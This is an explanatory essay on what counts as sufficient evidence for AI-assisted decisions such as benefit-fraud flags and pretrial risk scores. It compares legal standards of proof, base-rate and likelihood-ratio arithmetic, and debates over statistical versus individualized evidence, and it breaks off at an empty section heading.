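# Sufficient evidence for AI decisions: legal, scientific and machine learning standards compared

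## What it means for a decision to rest on sufficient evidence

Evidence is sufficient for a decision when there is enough of it, of good enough quality, to justify making that decision and acting on it. Courts, scientists, lending regulators and machine learning engineers each have their own tests for sufficiency, which developed separately and for different purposes. For example, a court needs a rule for ending a dispute, while a scientific field can leave a question open for years.

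Public bodies and companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to deny loans, flag suspected fraud, score criminal defendants and draft decisions on benefits. Asking whether such a decision has "enough evidence" can mean asking several different questions, and it is easy to present an answer to one as an answer to another.

### A benefits-fraud flag

In an invented case, a benefits agency runs a model over its housing claims every night. One night the model gives Mrs Hale's claim a fraud score of 0.91, with the label "undeclared partner". The agency stops her payment and writes to tell her that its records indicate a change in her household.

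British practice is close to this. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model to select which claims for Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, to review, while staff make the decisions. The department told Parliament in October 2026 that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. By contrast, Michigan's unemployment agency let software make fraud findings in the 2010s.

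Mrs Hale's complaint could take three forms. She could object that the agency knew too little about her household to conclude anything. This objection concerns case evidence, meaning the facts in the record about the particular person or event under judgment, such as her tenancy agreement, her bills and what she said when asked. She could object that nobody has good reason to trust this model. This concerns system evidence, meaning test results and other grounds for thinking that the AI system judges reliably in general. Or she could object that the letter does not give her a true account of why the payment stopped. The model's test scores would not answer a complaint about her file.

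### How the three questions come apart

A decision can lack sufficient evidence even when the agency can prove that its model is excellent. In Mrs Hale's case, the agency never obtained her tenancy record, so the software filled the gap with a typical value and still produced a score. Good test results on complete files do not show how well the model handles a file like hers, and the score cannot make up for the missing record because the model computed it without that record. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, apply the principle from the theory of knowledge that a decision inferred from defective information lacks warrant, even when the tool that draws the inference is flawless.

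They also distinguish a warranted decision from a correct one. They call a decision "normatively correct" if it matches the truth, and "epistemically correct" if it follows from comparing the probability supported by the person's true features with a risk threshold that the decision-maker has chosen. Mrs Hale may in fact have a partner at home even if the agency had no grounds for thinking so.

A recent British case, which involved data matching rather than AI, shows what can happen when an agency acts on too little evidence in thousands of cases. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, and it compared claimants with Home Office flight records to find people who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC knew it could not use the travel data in isolation, because they record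 an intention to travel and people cancel trips. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore first checked payroll tax records for signs of continuing UK employment, which removed 12% of the matches. For the 2025 rollout, HMRC dropped this upfront check, mainly because it had only temporary staff available, and suspended payments on 23,794 claims as it opened its enquiries.

By late July 2026 HMRC had closed about 23,700 of those cases and confirmed that about 14,400 of the claimants were eligible, its chief executive told the Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). Some families had come under suspicion because of airline bookings they never used, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. HMRC told the auditors that its staff made the decisions to suspend, without automated decision-making, but human involvement does not by itself add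 evidence to a file. The problem also occurs outside data matching. The Department for Work and Pensions rescinded almost 200 penalties issued between 2023 and 2025, and Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026) gives the department's reasons as procedural errors and "insufficient evidence".

In the reverse situation, Mrs Hale's file is full of evidence, including a joint tenancy, bank statements with shared rent, and an employer's record placing her partner at the same address. The agency passes the file to a general-purpose language model that nobody has tested on benefit claims, and the model outputs "fraud". A caseworker who read the same papers might well agree, and the decision could rest on the caseworker's reading, but not on the model's output, because the agency does not know how often such outputs are wrong.

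Test results for a similar task do not fill this gap. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of an employer who treats a model's score as evidence of an applicant's integrity. If the evidence supports using the score only to predict which staff will stay in the job, the employer must defend the decision on that narrower basis. HMRC's pilot had a similar weakness as a test of its rollout. The pilot used twelve months of travel data and an upfront payroll check. The rollout used five years of travel data without that check, and HMRC noticed the longer period only after the rollout had begun. The share of investigated matches that HMRC confirmed as ineligible fell from 54% to 38%. Part of that fall may come from HMRC later letting claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone, which made eligibility easier to show, but the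 pilot's figures still described a procedure that HMRC was no longer using.

Finally, a better letter might read, "We stopped your payment because the name Hale appears on two electricity accounts in your street, and our rule treats this as a sign of an undeclared partner." Every word is true, but the shared name is hopeless as evidence of a partner. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, uses "fidelity" for whether a record's statements about a decision are true, and distinguishes this from the decision's merits, which include whether the evidence was enough. On this view, a true record of a bad decision is valuable because a reviewer can use it to find the error. Mrs Hale can challenge the electricity rule, but she can do very little with "a change in your household", even if that phrase is based on a sound investigation.

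Uninformative explanations of decisions may be common. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed under the EU's Digital Services Act, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements, with only Brandes checking the results.

Technical explanations of a model's output have a related limit. A counterfactual explanation, a popular kind, gives a small change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision. A claimant might find the explanation absurd and take it as proof of a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when her intuition is right, the mismatch between it and the explanation shows only that the model goes wrong somewhere among cases similar to hers. Most models make such errors, and the decision about her may still have been correct.

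### What one flag is worth

The following example shows how much a flag from a well-tested tool adds to the evidence. Suppose that 2% of all claims are fraudulent. This is the base rate, the frequency of fraud before anyone looks at a flag. The figure is plausible, since the ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) puts British benefit fraud at 2.2%, though without stating whether that is a share of claims or of spending. Suppose also that the tool catches 90% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Each wrong flag is a false positive. Among 10,000 claims, the numbers are as follows.

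| | Fraudulent | Honest | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 flags, 180 are correct, or about 27%. This share is the tool's positive predictive value. If a flag is the only thing in the file on Mrs Hale's claim, it is almost three times as likely to be wrong as right.

The tool flags 5% of honest claimants, and 73% of its flags are wrong. People who hear "5% false positives" tend to expect far fewer wrong flags, because the phrase can also mean that 5% of flags are wrong. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) warns that "false positive" is ambiguous and that different parties misunderstand it. It also warns that low base rates produce many false positives even when screening is extremely accurate. Overall accuracy is no safer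 as a guide, since the tool sorts 94.9% of claims correctly but a tool that never flagged anyone would sort 98% correctly.

The strength of the flag as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a flag if there is fraud divided by the probability of a flag if there is not. Dividing 90% by 5% gives a ratio of 18. The odds of fraud before the flag are 2 to 98, and multiplying them by 18 gives 36 to 98, which is a probability of 27%. The flag is highly informative because it raises the probability of fraud more than thirteenfold, but fraud is still less likely than honesty.

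Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, turns the calculation round to find how strong a flag must be. If π is the base rate and α is the share of flags that should be correct, then

likelihood ratio ≥ [α / (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) / π]

With a 2% base rate, the second bracket is 49. For half the flags to be correct, the first bracket is 1, so the tool needs a ratio of 49. For 90% to be correct, the first bracket is 9, so the tool needs a ratio of 441. If the tool catches 90% of fraud, it can wrongly flag only about 1.8% of honest claims to reach the lower target. To reach the higher one, it can wrongly flag only about 0.2%, or about 20 of 9,800 honest claims.

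A likelihood ratio of 18 is higher than that of some tools in use. Pollanen puts the ratio for instruments that predict violent re-arrest before trial at roughly 2 to 6. For COMPAS, a commercial risk score, data from Broward County in Florida give a ratio of 4.3. The base rate in those data was 17.3%, and 47% of the "high risk" flags for violence were correct. At a base rate of 2%, the same ratio would make only 8% correct, so a positive predictive value measured in one population may not carry over to another. The likelihood ratio can also differ between populations. HMRC's travel flag was right for 39% of closed cases overall, but for only 82 of 826 (10%) in Northern Ireland, where people who flew out and came home across the Irish land border could look as if they had never returned.

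Evidence from the case can make up for what the flag lacks. If a caseworker finds a second item that is independent of the flag, their likelihood ratios multiply. Independent here means that the two occur together no more often than chance would produce among honest claims, and likewise among fraudulent ones. After a flag with a ratio of 18, a second item with a ratio of about 2.7 brings the probability of fraud to 50%, and one with a ratio of 24.5 brings it to 90%. Evidence can also lower the probability, as a payslip from a UK employer does for someone suspected of living abroad. HMRC restored its upfront payroll check in March 2026, along with other changes, and almost half of the first 650 or so cases it closed were ineligible. That figure is early, since most of the nearly 4,100 new enquiries are still open.

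A tool is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases it scores at 80% turn out true. Mrs Hale's claim scored 0.91. If only 27% of claims with scores near 0.91 prove fraudulent, the score is badly calibrated, and the agency can rescale it to 0.27 so that the caseworker sees an accurate probability. But Pollanen proves that rescaling scores without changing the order of the claims leaves the likelihood ratio at each corresponding cut-off unchanged, so the same 490 honest claimants stay on the list. A stricter cut-off could take some of them off, but would usually miss more fraud.

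### Four things a sufficiency rule must settle

This arithmetic does not determine whether the agency acted properly. A 27% chance of fraud may be enough reason for a caseworker to review a claim, but it is a poor reason to cut off somebody's rent. The agency needs a rule for deciding which action the evidence justifies. Any rule of sufficient evidence must settle four things: what must be shown, who must show it, how strongly it must be shown, and what happens if it is not.

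*A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) quotes an account by Prakken and Sartor in which the burden of persuasion determines both which party must prove a proposition to win and what standard of proof that party must meet. The proposition itself must be stated precisely, because "This claim contains an error", "Mrs Hale has a partner living with her" and "Mrs Hale lied about it" require different evidence. A model trained on past overpayments may be relevant to the first but hardly at all to the last.

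Who bears the burden of proof matters most when one side holds the evidence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* argues that an institution relying on a model's inference should have to support it, because the person affected may lack the means to disprove it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) finds this problem in litigation. Challengers often fail before trial because they need clear evidence to justify a request for disclosure but cannot get that evidence without disclosure.

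How strong the evidence must be depends on what follows from the finding. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) requires a person contesting an algorithmic decision to show only a serious possibility of error, because success at that stage triggers a review and does not yet overturn the decision. The case for requiring stronger evidence grows with the harm an action does, and stopping a payment does more harm than opening a review.

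The fourth element, which a model's score leaves out entirely, is a default rule for when the evidence is insufficient. Courts must rule even when the facts are unclear, so they decide an unproven point against the party that had the burden of proof. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, argue that an AI system would undermine procedural justice if it decided a case on weak evidence instead of identifying the point as "unproven" and applying the default. They see poor calibration as an obstacle because a system must detect that its evidence is insufficient before it can apply the default.

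In its first rollout, HMRC stopped a family's payments when it opened an enquiry, gave the family a month to send evidence of UK residence, and ended the benefit if they did not respond. Not answering the letter therefore had the same effect on a family's income as proof that they had emigrated. From March 2026, HMRC gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments. Claimants still had to provide the proof, but eligible families kept receiving money while they looked for the documents.

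## Legal burdens and standards of proof

Ross points out in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that a judge cannot answer "maybe", because the accused must either go to prison or go home. When the evidence does not settle the matter, the burden of persuasion decides the case.

### The burdens of production and persuasion

Suppose the agency sues Mrs Hale to recover past payments. After hearing everyone, the judge still cannot tell whether her partner lived with her or only visited. Whichever party has the burden of persuasion, the agency or Mrs Hale, then loses on this point. The judge can apply this default without deciding whether the partner lived there.

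Usually each side must prove its own claims. Linna and Linna note that this rule has exceptions for weaker parties such as consumers, and that courts can consider how hard it is to prove a negative. Mrs Hale would face that difficulty if she had to prove that nobody had moved in.

The burden of production applies earlier and requires a party to bring enough evidence for the issue to be considered at all. US judges enforce this by asking whether a reasonable jury could find the disputed fact to the required standard. *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof* (Pardo, 2025) describes this test in detail. If the answer is no, the judge can end the case before trial, during it, or after the jury's verdict. However, judges do not review criminal acquittals for sufficiency of evidence.

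Pardo stresses how low this bar is. The judge does not decide which reading of the evidence is best, so either verdict is normally acceptable in a case that properly reaches a jury. "Sufficient evidence" can therefore mean enough to reach a jury or enough to win. If the agency had no other evidence, the flag on Mrs Hale's claim would probably fail even the lower test. Such flags are right 27% of the time, so nobody could reasonably conclude from one that fraud was more likely than not.

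### Three standards of proof

US courts use three main standards. The lowest, and the default in civil cases, is preponderance of the evidence, which British courts call the balance of probabilities. On the common reading, a party meets it by showing that its claim is more likely true than false. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court explained that the two sides in an ordinary dispute over money should share the risk of error roughly equally.

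*Addington* required the middle standard, clear and convincing evidence, for committing someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. Frank Addington, whose mother had asked a Texas court to commit him, accepted that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was probably dangerous. The Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance was enough, while Addington argued for the criminal standard. The U.S. Supreme Court chose the middle standard, reasoning that a person who stands to lose much more than the state should not bear an equal share of the risk of error. Some US jurisdictions also require this standard in civil fraud cases, because a mistaken finding would damage the defendant's reputation.

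The highest standard is proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court considered it in *In re Winship* (1970), after a New York judge found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge accepted that the proof might leave a reasonable doubt, but relied on a state law that required only a preponderance of the evidence. The boy faced up to six years in a training school. The Court reversed, holding that the Constitution requires the state to prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, whether the accused is a child or an adult.

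New York's highest court had called the difference between the two standards "tenuous". The Supreme Court replied that the trial judge had distinguished them and that the choice between them had decided the case. The two standards can also lead to different outcomes in separate trials over the same killings. A criminal jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, but the victims' families later won a civil suit against him.

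Courts are much less willing to state in numbers how strong the evidence must be. In *Winship*, Justice Harlan quoted the evidence scholar John Wigmore's remark that nobody had yet found a way to measure the intensity of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) cites a US appeals court that refused to define reasonable doubt because definitions only "muddy the water". Pardo reports that jury instructions generally avoid the phrase "50 percent" even for preponderance.

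Judges can put numbers on standards of proof when researchers ask them to. In a survey of federal judges that Pollanen cites, the average answers were about 55% for preponderance of the evidence and 75% for clear and convincing evidence. According to Ross, judges in some surveys put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at roughly 90%. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe objected in 1971 that formulas would lead jurors to see their role as mechanical and lose sight of its human side. That is a serious concern about juries, but an agency that lets software act on a score has already chosen a number as its cut-off and should be able to defend it.

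### Deriving a threshold from the costs of error

One way to defend a cut-off is to derive it from the harm each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence, that the allegation is true. Let *A* be the harm done by a wrong adverse decision, such as convicting an innocent person, and *F* the harm done by a wrong favourable decision, such as acquitting a guilty one. The expected harm of a decision is the harm it does if it is wrong, multiplied by the probability that it is wrong.

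1. A decision against the person is wrong only if the allegation is false, which has probability 1 − *p*. Its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *A*.
2. A decision for the person is wrong only if the allegation is true. Its expected cost is *p* × *F*.
3. The adverse decision has the lower expected cost only if (1 − *p*) × *A* < *p* × *F*.
4. Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) × *F* gives the rule:

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *A* / *F*

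The left side is the odds that the allegation is true. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the ratio on the right is 1, and *p* must exceed 0.5. If a wrong adverse decision is nine times as bad, *p* must exceed 0.9, because 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The rule can also be used to calculate the ratio that a given threshold implies. The table lists these ratios for thresholds that legal scholars have suggested for each standard.

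| Standard | Suggested threshold | Implied cost ratio, *A* / *F* |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | 0.5 | 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 0.75 to 0.8 | 3 to 4 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 0.9 to 0.95 | 9 to 19 |

In *In re Winship*, Justice Harlan wrote that society does not regard convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one as equal harms.

For Mrs Hale, the odds of fraud after the flag are 180 to 490, or about 0.37. Stopping her payment on the flag alone would make sense only if a wrongful stop did less than 0.37 times as much harm as a wrongly paid claim, which is hard to defend when the money pays somebody's rent. But if a needless review does one-twentieth of the harm of a missed fraud, opening a review is justified once the probability of fraud exceeds about 5%. After the flag, that probability is about 27%.

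This version of the rule includes only the harm from mistakes. Adding the benefits of correct decisions changes the numbers but not the method. The rule also implies that the threshold should depend on the stakes, so a murder charge might need stronger proof than a petty theft charge. Scholars disagree about whether the law should work that way.

Choosing the cost ratio is harder. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that the criminal standard gives too little weight to the people whom wrongly acquitted offenders go on to harm. At one point Laudan suggested a threshold of around 65%, which implies a cost ratio of less than 2. Ross notes that critics have attacked Laudan's use of crime statistics, but also gives an objection that would apply even if the statistics were sound. If crime became bad enough, the same reasoning would allow the state to imprison people on reasonable suspicion. Ross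 concludes that the expected consequences of punishment should have no role in setting the standard for guilt. Someone who accepts this could still use the formula for decisions that involve no blame, such as which claims to review.

### Why a 0.9 threshold does not guarantee the Blackstone ratio

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A threshold of about 0.9 weights the two mistakes in roughly that ratio within one decision. How often each mistake occurs across many decisions depends on how strong the cases are, so the threshold would not ensure errors in the same proportion.

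Two hypothetical courts each try 1,000 people and convict only when they estimate the probability of guilt to be above 0.9. Both courts' estimates are well calibrated.

| | Court 1 | Court 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People convicted | 900, each at 0.92 | 500, each at 0.99 |
| Innocent people among them | 72 | 5 |
| People acquitted | 100, each at 0.10 | 500, each at 0.80 |
| Guilty people among them | 10 | 400 |
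| Guilty acquitted per innocent convicted | 0.14 | 80 |

Although both courts apply the threshold perfectly, Court 1 convicts about seven innocent people for every guilty person it acquits, while Court 2 acquits 80 guilty people for every innocent person it convicts. These are expected numbers, and the actual ones could differ by chance.

A threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest expected mistakes in total, whatever the mix of cases. At 0.5, Court 2 would convict everybody and make 105 mistakes instead of 405. It would convict 400 more guilty people, but also 100 more innocent ones. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the 100 extra wrongful convictions would do more harm than the 400 extra correct ones would prevent.

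Other rules besides the standard of proof also affect the balance of errors. Pardo points out that US defendants have constitutional rights that make convictions harder, whatever standard the jury applies. An agency that wants a particular ratio of errors therefore has to measure the errors its whole procedure produces on its own caseload, because choosing a cut-off is not enough to achieve that ratio.

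### The conjunction problem

Treating a standard of proof as a probability threshold causes a problem when a claim has several elements. Suppose the agency must prove both that Mrs Hale's partner lived with her and that she knew she had to report it, and the evidence makes each element 70% probable. US courts apply the standard to each element separately, so the agency wins because 70% is above 50%. But if the elements are independent, the probability that both are true is 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so the agency wins even though its claim is slightly more likely to be false than true. With a third independent element at 70%, the joint probability would be only 34%.

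The joint probability depends on whether the elements are independent. It can be as high as 0.7 if they tend to be true together, and as low as 0.4 if they tend not to be. The problem remains, because the joint probability will still fall below 0.5 in some cases.

The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed comparing the agency's full story with each alternative separately. The probability that only the first element is true is 0.21, the probability that only the second is true is also 0.21, and the probability that neither is true is 0.09. The agency's story, at 0.49, is more probable than any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives an objection by the philosopher Rafal Urbaniak that the three alternatives add up to 0.51, and Mrs Hale is not liable if any one of them is true.

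Another reply is to drop the separate tests and judge the whole claim on all the evidence. This makes the threshold consistent, but it departs from the element-by-element rule. Software that follows that rule, finding against everyone who scores above 0.5 on every element, will sometimes find against people when the claim as a whole is probably false.

### Relative plausibility and the levels-of-analysis reply

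Some scholars reject the probabilistic reading of standards of proof. In their theory of relative plausibility, Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that trials are contests between explanations. The better explanation wins under the preponderance standard, but under the criminal standard a plausible innocent explanation can raise a reasonable doubt even if the prosecution's explanation is stronger.

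In this theory, judges and jurors ask whether an explanation is consistent with the evidence, whether important parts of it lack support, how well it fits what people already know about the world, and whether there is a plausible alternative. They compare whole explanations, so they do not need to multiply the probabilities of separate elements. Pardo argues that US judges also review sufficiency this way, and that exact thresholds create an "illusion of precision". If a judge could measure precisely whether the evidence met the standard, the jury would have almost nothing left to do.

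Relative plausibility describes trials well, but it leaves open how much better an explanation must be, and critics have complained that its relationship to probability is unclear. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, replies that the two views are compatible, because relative plausibility describes the task of comparing explanations and probability theory supplies a method for carrying it out. Lazic compares this to sorting a list of numbers, where showing that one sorting method is clumsy does not show that the task is something other than sorting.

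The argument relies on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox. Roughly, if people express plausibility in numbers and follow a few rules of consistency, such as reaching the same answer whatever order they consider the evidence in, their numbers must behave like probabilities. The relative plausibility of two stories is then the probability of one divided by the probability of the other. This is a good answer to the complaint that jurors do not calculate, because they can judge the evidence as a whole and still be more or less consistent with probability theory.

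Lazic's argument is less convincing on conjunction. Lazic first questions why anyone should compute the joint probability, since the law requires only that each element meet the standard. Lazic then multiplies the odds for the two elements, (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3), to get 5.4 in the plaintiff's favour. But 5.4 is the probability that both elements are true (0.49) divided by the probability that both are false (0.09). Mrs Hale needs only one of them to be false, which makes the odds 0.49 to 0.51.

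The same gap can appear with a single claim. Lazic compares the prosecution's explanation only with the account the defence puts forward, not with every way the prosecution could be wrong. Suppose the agency's story has a probability of 0.3, Mrs Hale's story has a probability of 0.1, and possibilities that nobody raised make up the other 0.6. The agency's story is three times as plausible as hers but 70% likely to be false. A rule that favours the better story would decide against her, while a 0.5 threshold would not. The two views may be compatible as descriptions of reasoning, but a court or agency still has to choose which comparison to make.

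There is further dispute about whether a high probability is enough when it comes only from statistics about a group, and whether the evidence must also be reasonably complete.

### Risk tools and the likelihood ratio wall

Thresholds matter in practice when courts use tools that predict violence. Pretrial risk tools score more than a million US defendants a year, and a "high risk" label can influence whether a judge detains someone before trial. Pollanen asks how strong such a label would have to be to meet the probabilities that lawyers associate with the standards of proof. Violent re-arrest before trial is rare, at about 2% to 5% in most places, so the label would need a high likelihood ratio. Pollanen calls this requirement the "likelihood ratio wall".

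| Rate of violent re-arrest | Ratio needed for 50% of labels to be correct | Ratio needed for 75% | Share correct with a ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 57 | 17% |
| 3% | 32 | 97 | 11% |
| 2% | 49 | 147 | 8% |

A ratio of 4 is in the middle of the range for current tools. With this ratio and a 3% base rate, only about one label in nine is correct. If judges detained everyone with the label, they would detain about nine people to prevent one violent offence, assuming detention prevents it. Pollanen calls this the "number needed to detain".

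Validation studies of these tools usually report the AUC, the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend than to one who does not. A review of 19 instruments found a median AUC of 0.68 for violent reoffending. The AUC does not change when the outcome becomes rarer, so a tool can keep the same AUC while far fewer of its high-risk labels are correct.

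The most serious objection is that researchers can observe reoffending only among people whom judges released. If judges detain the most dangerous defendants, the rate among all defendants is higher than the observed rate. Pollanen describes this as making the analysis more conservative, but a higher rate would lower the required ratio, which helps defenders of the tools. The better reply is that the gap is too big for this to close, since doubling the rate from 3% to 6% still leaves a required ratio of about 16. Pollanen also cites a study of quasi-randomly assigned judges in which releasing borderline defendants raised violent crime by only about half a percentage point.

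Policing can make the labels less reliable for some groups. Many tools count arrests, pending charges and similar records, which people in heavily policed areas are more likely to have even if they never become violent. In a constructed example, Pollanen gives two groups the same 3% rate of violence and assumes the tool is equally likely to catch those who will be violent in each group. Among people who will not be violent, each risk marker appears in 15% of one group and 35% of the other. About 64% of labels are correct in the first group, but only 11% in the second. The size of that gap depends on the chosen numbers. In real data from Broward County, error rates also differed between groups. Among defendants who did not violently reoffend, COMPAS wrongly labelled 14.2% of Black defendants and 4.9% of white defendants. Those data cannot show how much of the difference policing caused.

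This does not prove that detention decisions break the law. Pollanen uses the standards of proof only as analogies, because pretrial law varies between jurisdictions and usually does not express dangerousness as a probability. Federal law requires clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions would reasonably protect the public, but it does not require a label to be correct 75% of the time. The wall also applies to rare outcomes. For re-arrest on any charge, which has a base rate of around 25%, a likelihood ratio of 4 would make about 57% of labels correct.

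A standard of proof applies to the evidence as a whole, and a label is only one part of it. At a 3% base rate, a judge given a label with a likelihood ratio of 4 would need other evidence with a combined ratio of about 8 to bring the probability to one half. A specific and credible threat against a witness might be that strong. The defendant's criminal record probably would not add that much, because it is usually already an input to the tool.

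At 11%, the odds of violence are about 1 to 8. Under the cost formula, a judge who detained someone on the "high risk" label alone would have to believe that failing to prevent a violent offence is at least eight times as bad as detaining someone who would not have committed one. Otherwise, detention would not reduce expected harm. That weighting comes close to reversing Blackstone's ratio. Somebody could defend it for the most serious violence, but they would have to do so openly, and the label does not show that anyone has chosen it.

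In *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court similarly doubted that a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a person was mentally ill and likely to be dangerous, and partly for that reason accepted a lower standard. Pollanen instead recommends that courts stop using the "high risk" label to support high-confidence detention decisions when fewer than 20% of labels are correct. The Court's reasons do not transfer easily to pretrial detention. The Court noted that doctors and relatives would keep observing a committed patient and could correct a mistake, and that untreated illness harms the patient. A defendant jailed before trial does not need treatment for being "high risk", and while the defendant is in custody, nobody can observe whether the prediction was wrong.

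## Group statistics and evidence about the individual

A high probability can come entirely from facts about other people. If most tenants in Mrs Hale's building had hidden a partner from the agency, it would be more likely than not that she had too. Many lawyers and philosophers think a court should not find against her on that basis, however large the majority. They ask for individualized evidence, meaning evidence tied to what this person did rather than statistics about a group the person belongs to. This demand is a problem for AI systems, because most of them score a person by comparison with other people in past data.

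### Gatecrasher, Blue Bus and Prisoner

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three invented cases from the 1970s that set up the problem.

- **Gatecrasher.** A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. The organizers issued no paper tickets, and no witness can say who paid. They sue one spectator for not paying.
- **Blue Bus.** A bus runs down Mrs Brown, who is colour-blind, and nobody else sees it. The Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses in town, so she sues that company.
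- **Prisoner.** In a prison yard, 99 of 100 prisoners attack and kill a guard. One takes no part, but nobody can tell which one. The state charges one of the hundred with murder.

The cases support an argument against treating a standard of proof as nothing more than a probability threshold:

1. If passing the threshold were sufficient, a court should find against a defendant whenever the evidence makes the claim probable enough.
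2. The probability is 50.1% for the spectator and 80% for the bus company, and the civil threshold is 50%. It is 99% for the prisoner, which is above the 90% to 95% that scholars suggest for criminal trials.
3. A verdict against any of these defendants would be wrong.
4. Passing the threshold is therefore not sufficient.

The third step relies on intuition, though a widespread one. The organizers could win the same lawsuit against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. In a mock-jury experiment published in 1992, a large majority refused to find a defendant liable on statistics alone. Ross notes that psychologists now call this reluctance the Wells effect, after the experimenter.

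A higher threshold would not solve the problem. Smith points out in *Civil Liability and the 50%+ Standard of Proof* that people are reluctant to hold the company liable even if it owns 95% of the buses, yet they would accept an eyewitness who identified the bus as blue, although eyewitnesses are often less than 95% reliable. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two cases in which the evidence is equally strong. In one, the company owns 70% of the buses. In the other, a witness says the bus was blue, and 70% of such identifications are correct. Courts typically accept the witness's testimony and reject the market share evidence, though the risk of error is the same.

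But courts are not consistent about this. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* points out that they accept purely statistical evidence in lawsuits over harmful substances. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), several companies had sold the same cancer-causing drug and nobody could tell whose product had harmed the plaintiff, so the court used market shares to assign liability.

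### Four accounts of what is missing

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that group statistics seem inadequate because they lack an appropriate causal connection to the alleged fact. Thomson's examples involve taxis, but the same reasoning applies to buses. A witness's impression of a blue bus has this connection, because the bus being blue would explain why it looked blue. A drunken staff party at the company that evening would also have it, because the party would help explain why one of the company's buses hit somebody. The company's market share lacks it, because it neither caused the accident nor resulted from it.

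Statistics can pass this test. Thomson imagines a rejected job applicant who shows that the racial make-up of the employer's workforce differs widely from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the workforce figures and the rejection, so the figures are individualized evidence.

Gatecrasher is harder for this account. If the spectator sneaked in, that is one reason the organizers received only 499 payments, so the count is causally connected to what he did. The account has to exclude this connection as not "appropriate", presumably because it would hold equally well for any other spectator who sneaked in.

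Enoch and colleagues propose sensitivity instead. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. They compare two people who believe their lottery tickets lost, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. One relies on the odds alone, while the other has checked the winning numbers in a newspaper. Only the second seems to know that the ticket lost. If it had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number and the reader would have believed that it won. In the bus case, the witness would probably not have called the bus blue if it had been red, but the Blue Bus company would still have owned 80% of the buses.

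Sensitivity also gives the expected answer in Prisoner. If the accused had stood aside and everyone else had acted as they did, 98 of 100 prisoners would have attacked, and a court relying on percentages would still have convicted him. But if the spectator in Gatecrasher had paid, the organizers would have counted 500 payments and lost, because the probability that he had not paid would have been exactly 50%. The court's belief in Gatecrasher is therefore sensitive, but only because the numbers are so close, and it would not be sensitive if the organizers had counted 400 payments.

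Enoch and colleagues base their case for distrusting statistics on incentives, not on the view that courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. In the Prisoner example, if the state can convict a prisoner whether or not he joins the attack, the threat of punishment gives him no reason to stay out of it. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* repeats that their account of knowledge was never meant to justify conclusions about evidence law.

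Smith's account uses "normic support". Evidence normically supports a claim if finding that evidence when the claim is false would need more explanation than finding it when the claim is true. If a clear video shows a prisoner attacking the guard but he did not take part, something must explain the video, such as tampering. If he is the one prisoner in a hundred who stood aside, nothing further needs explaining. A 99% frequency is therefore not enough on this account, because "normal" does not mean frequent. The payment count in Gatecrasher and the market share in Blue Bus are insufficient for the same reason.

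In the philosopher Sarah Moss's version of the civil standard, the court must be at least 50% confident that the defendant is liable, and this confidence must amount to knowledge. Her criminal standard requires knowledge that guilt is extremely likely, or simply knowledge of guilt. These standards exclude the three cases only if bare statistics cannot provide such knowledge. A sceptic could reply that the judge in Blue Bus does know that the company is 80% likely to be responsible, so Moss's account needs a further explanation of why that does not count.

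### Misleading witnesses

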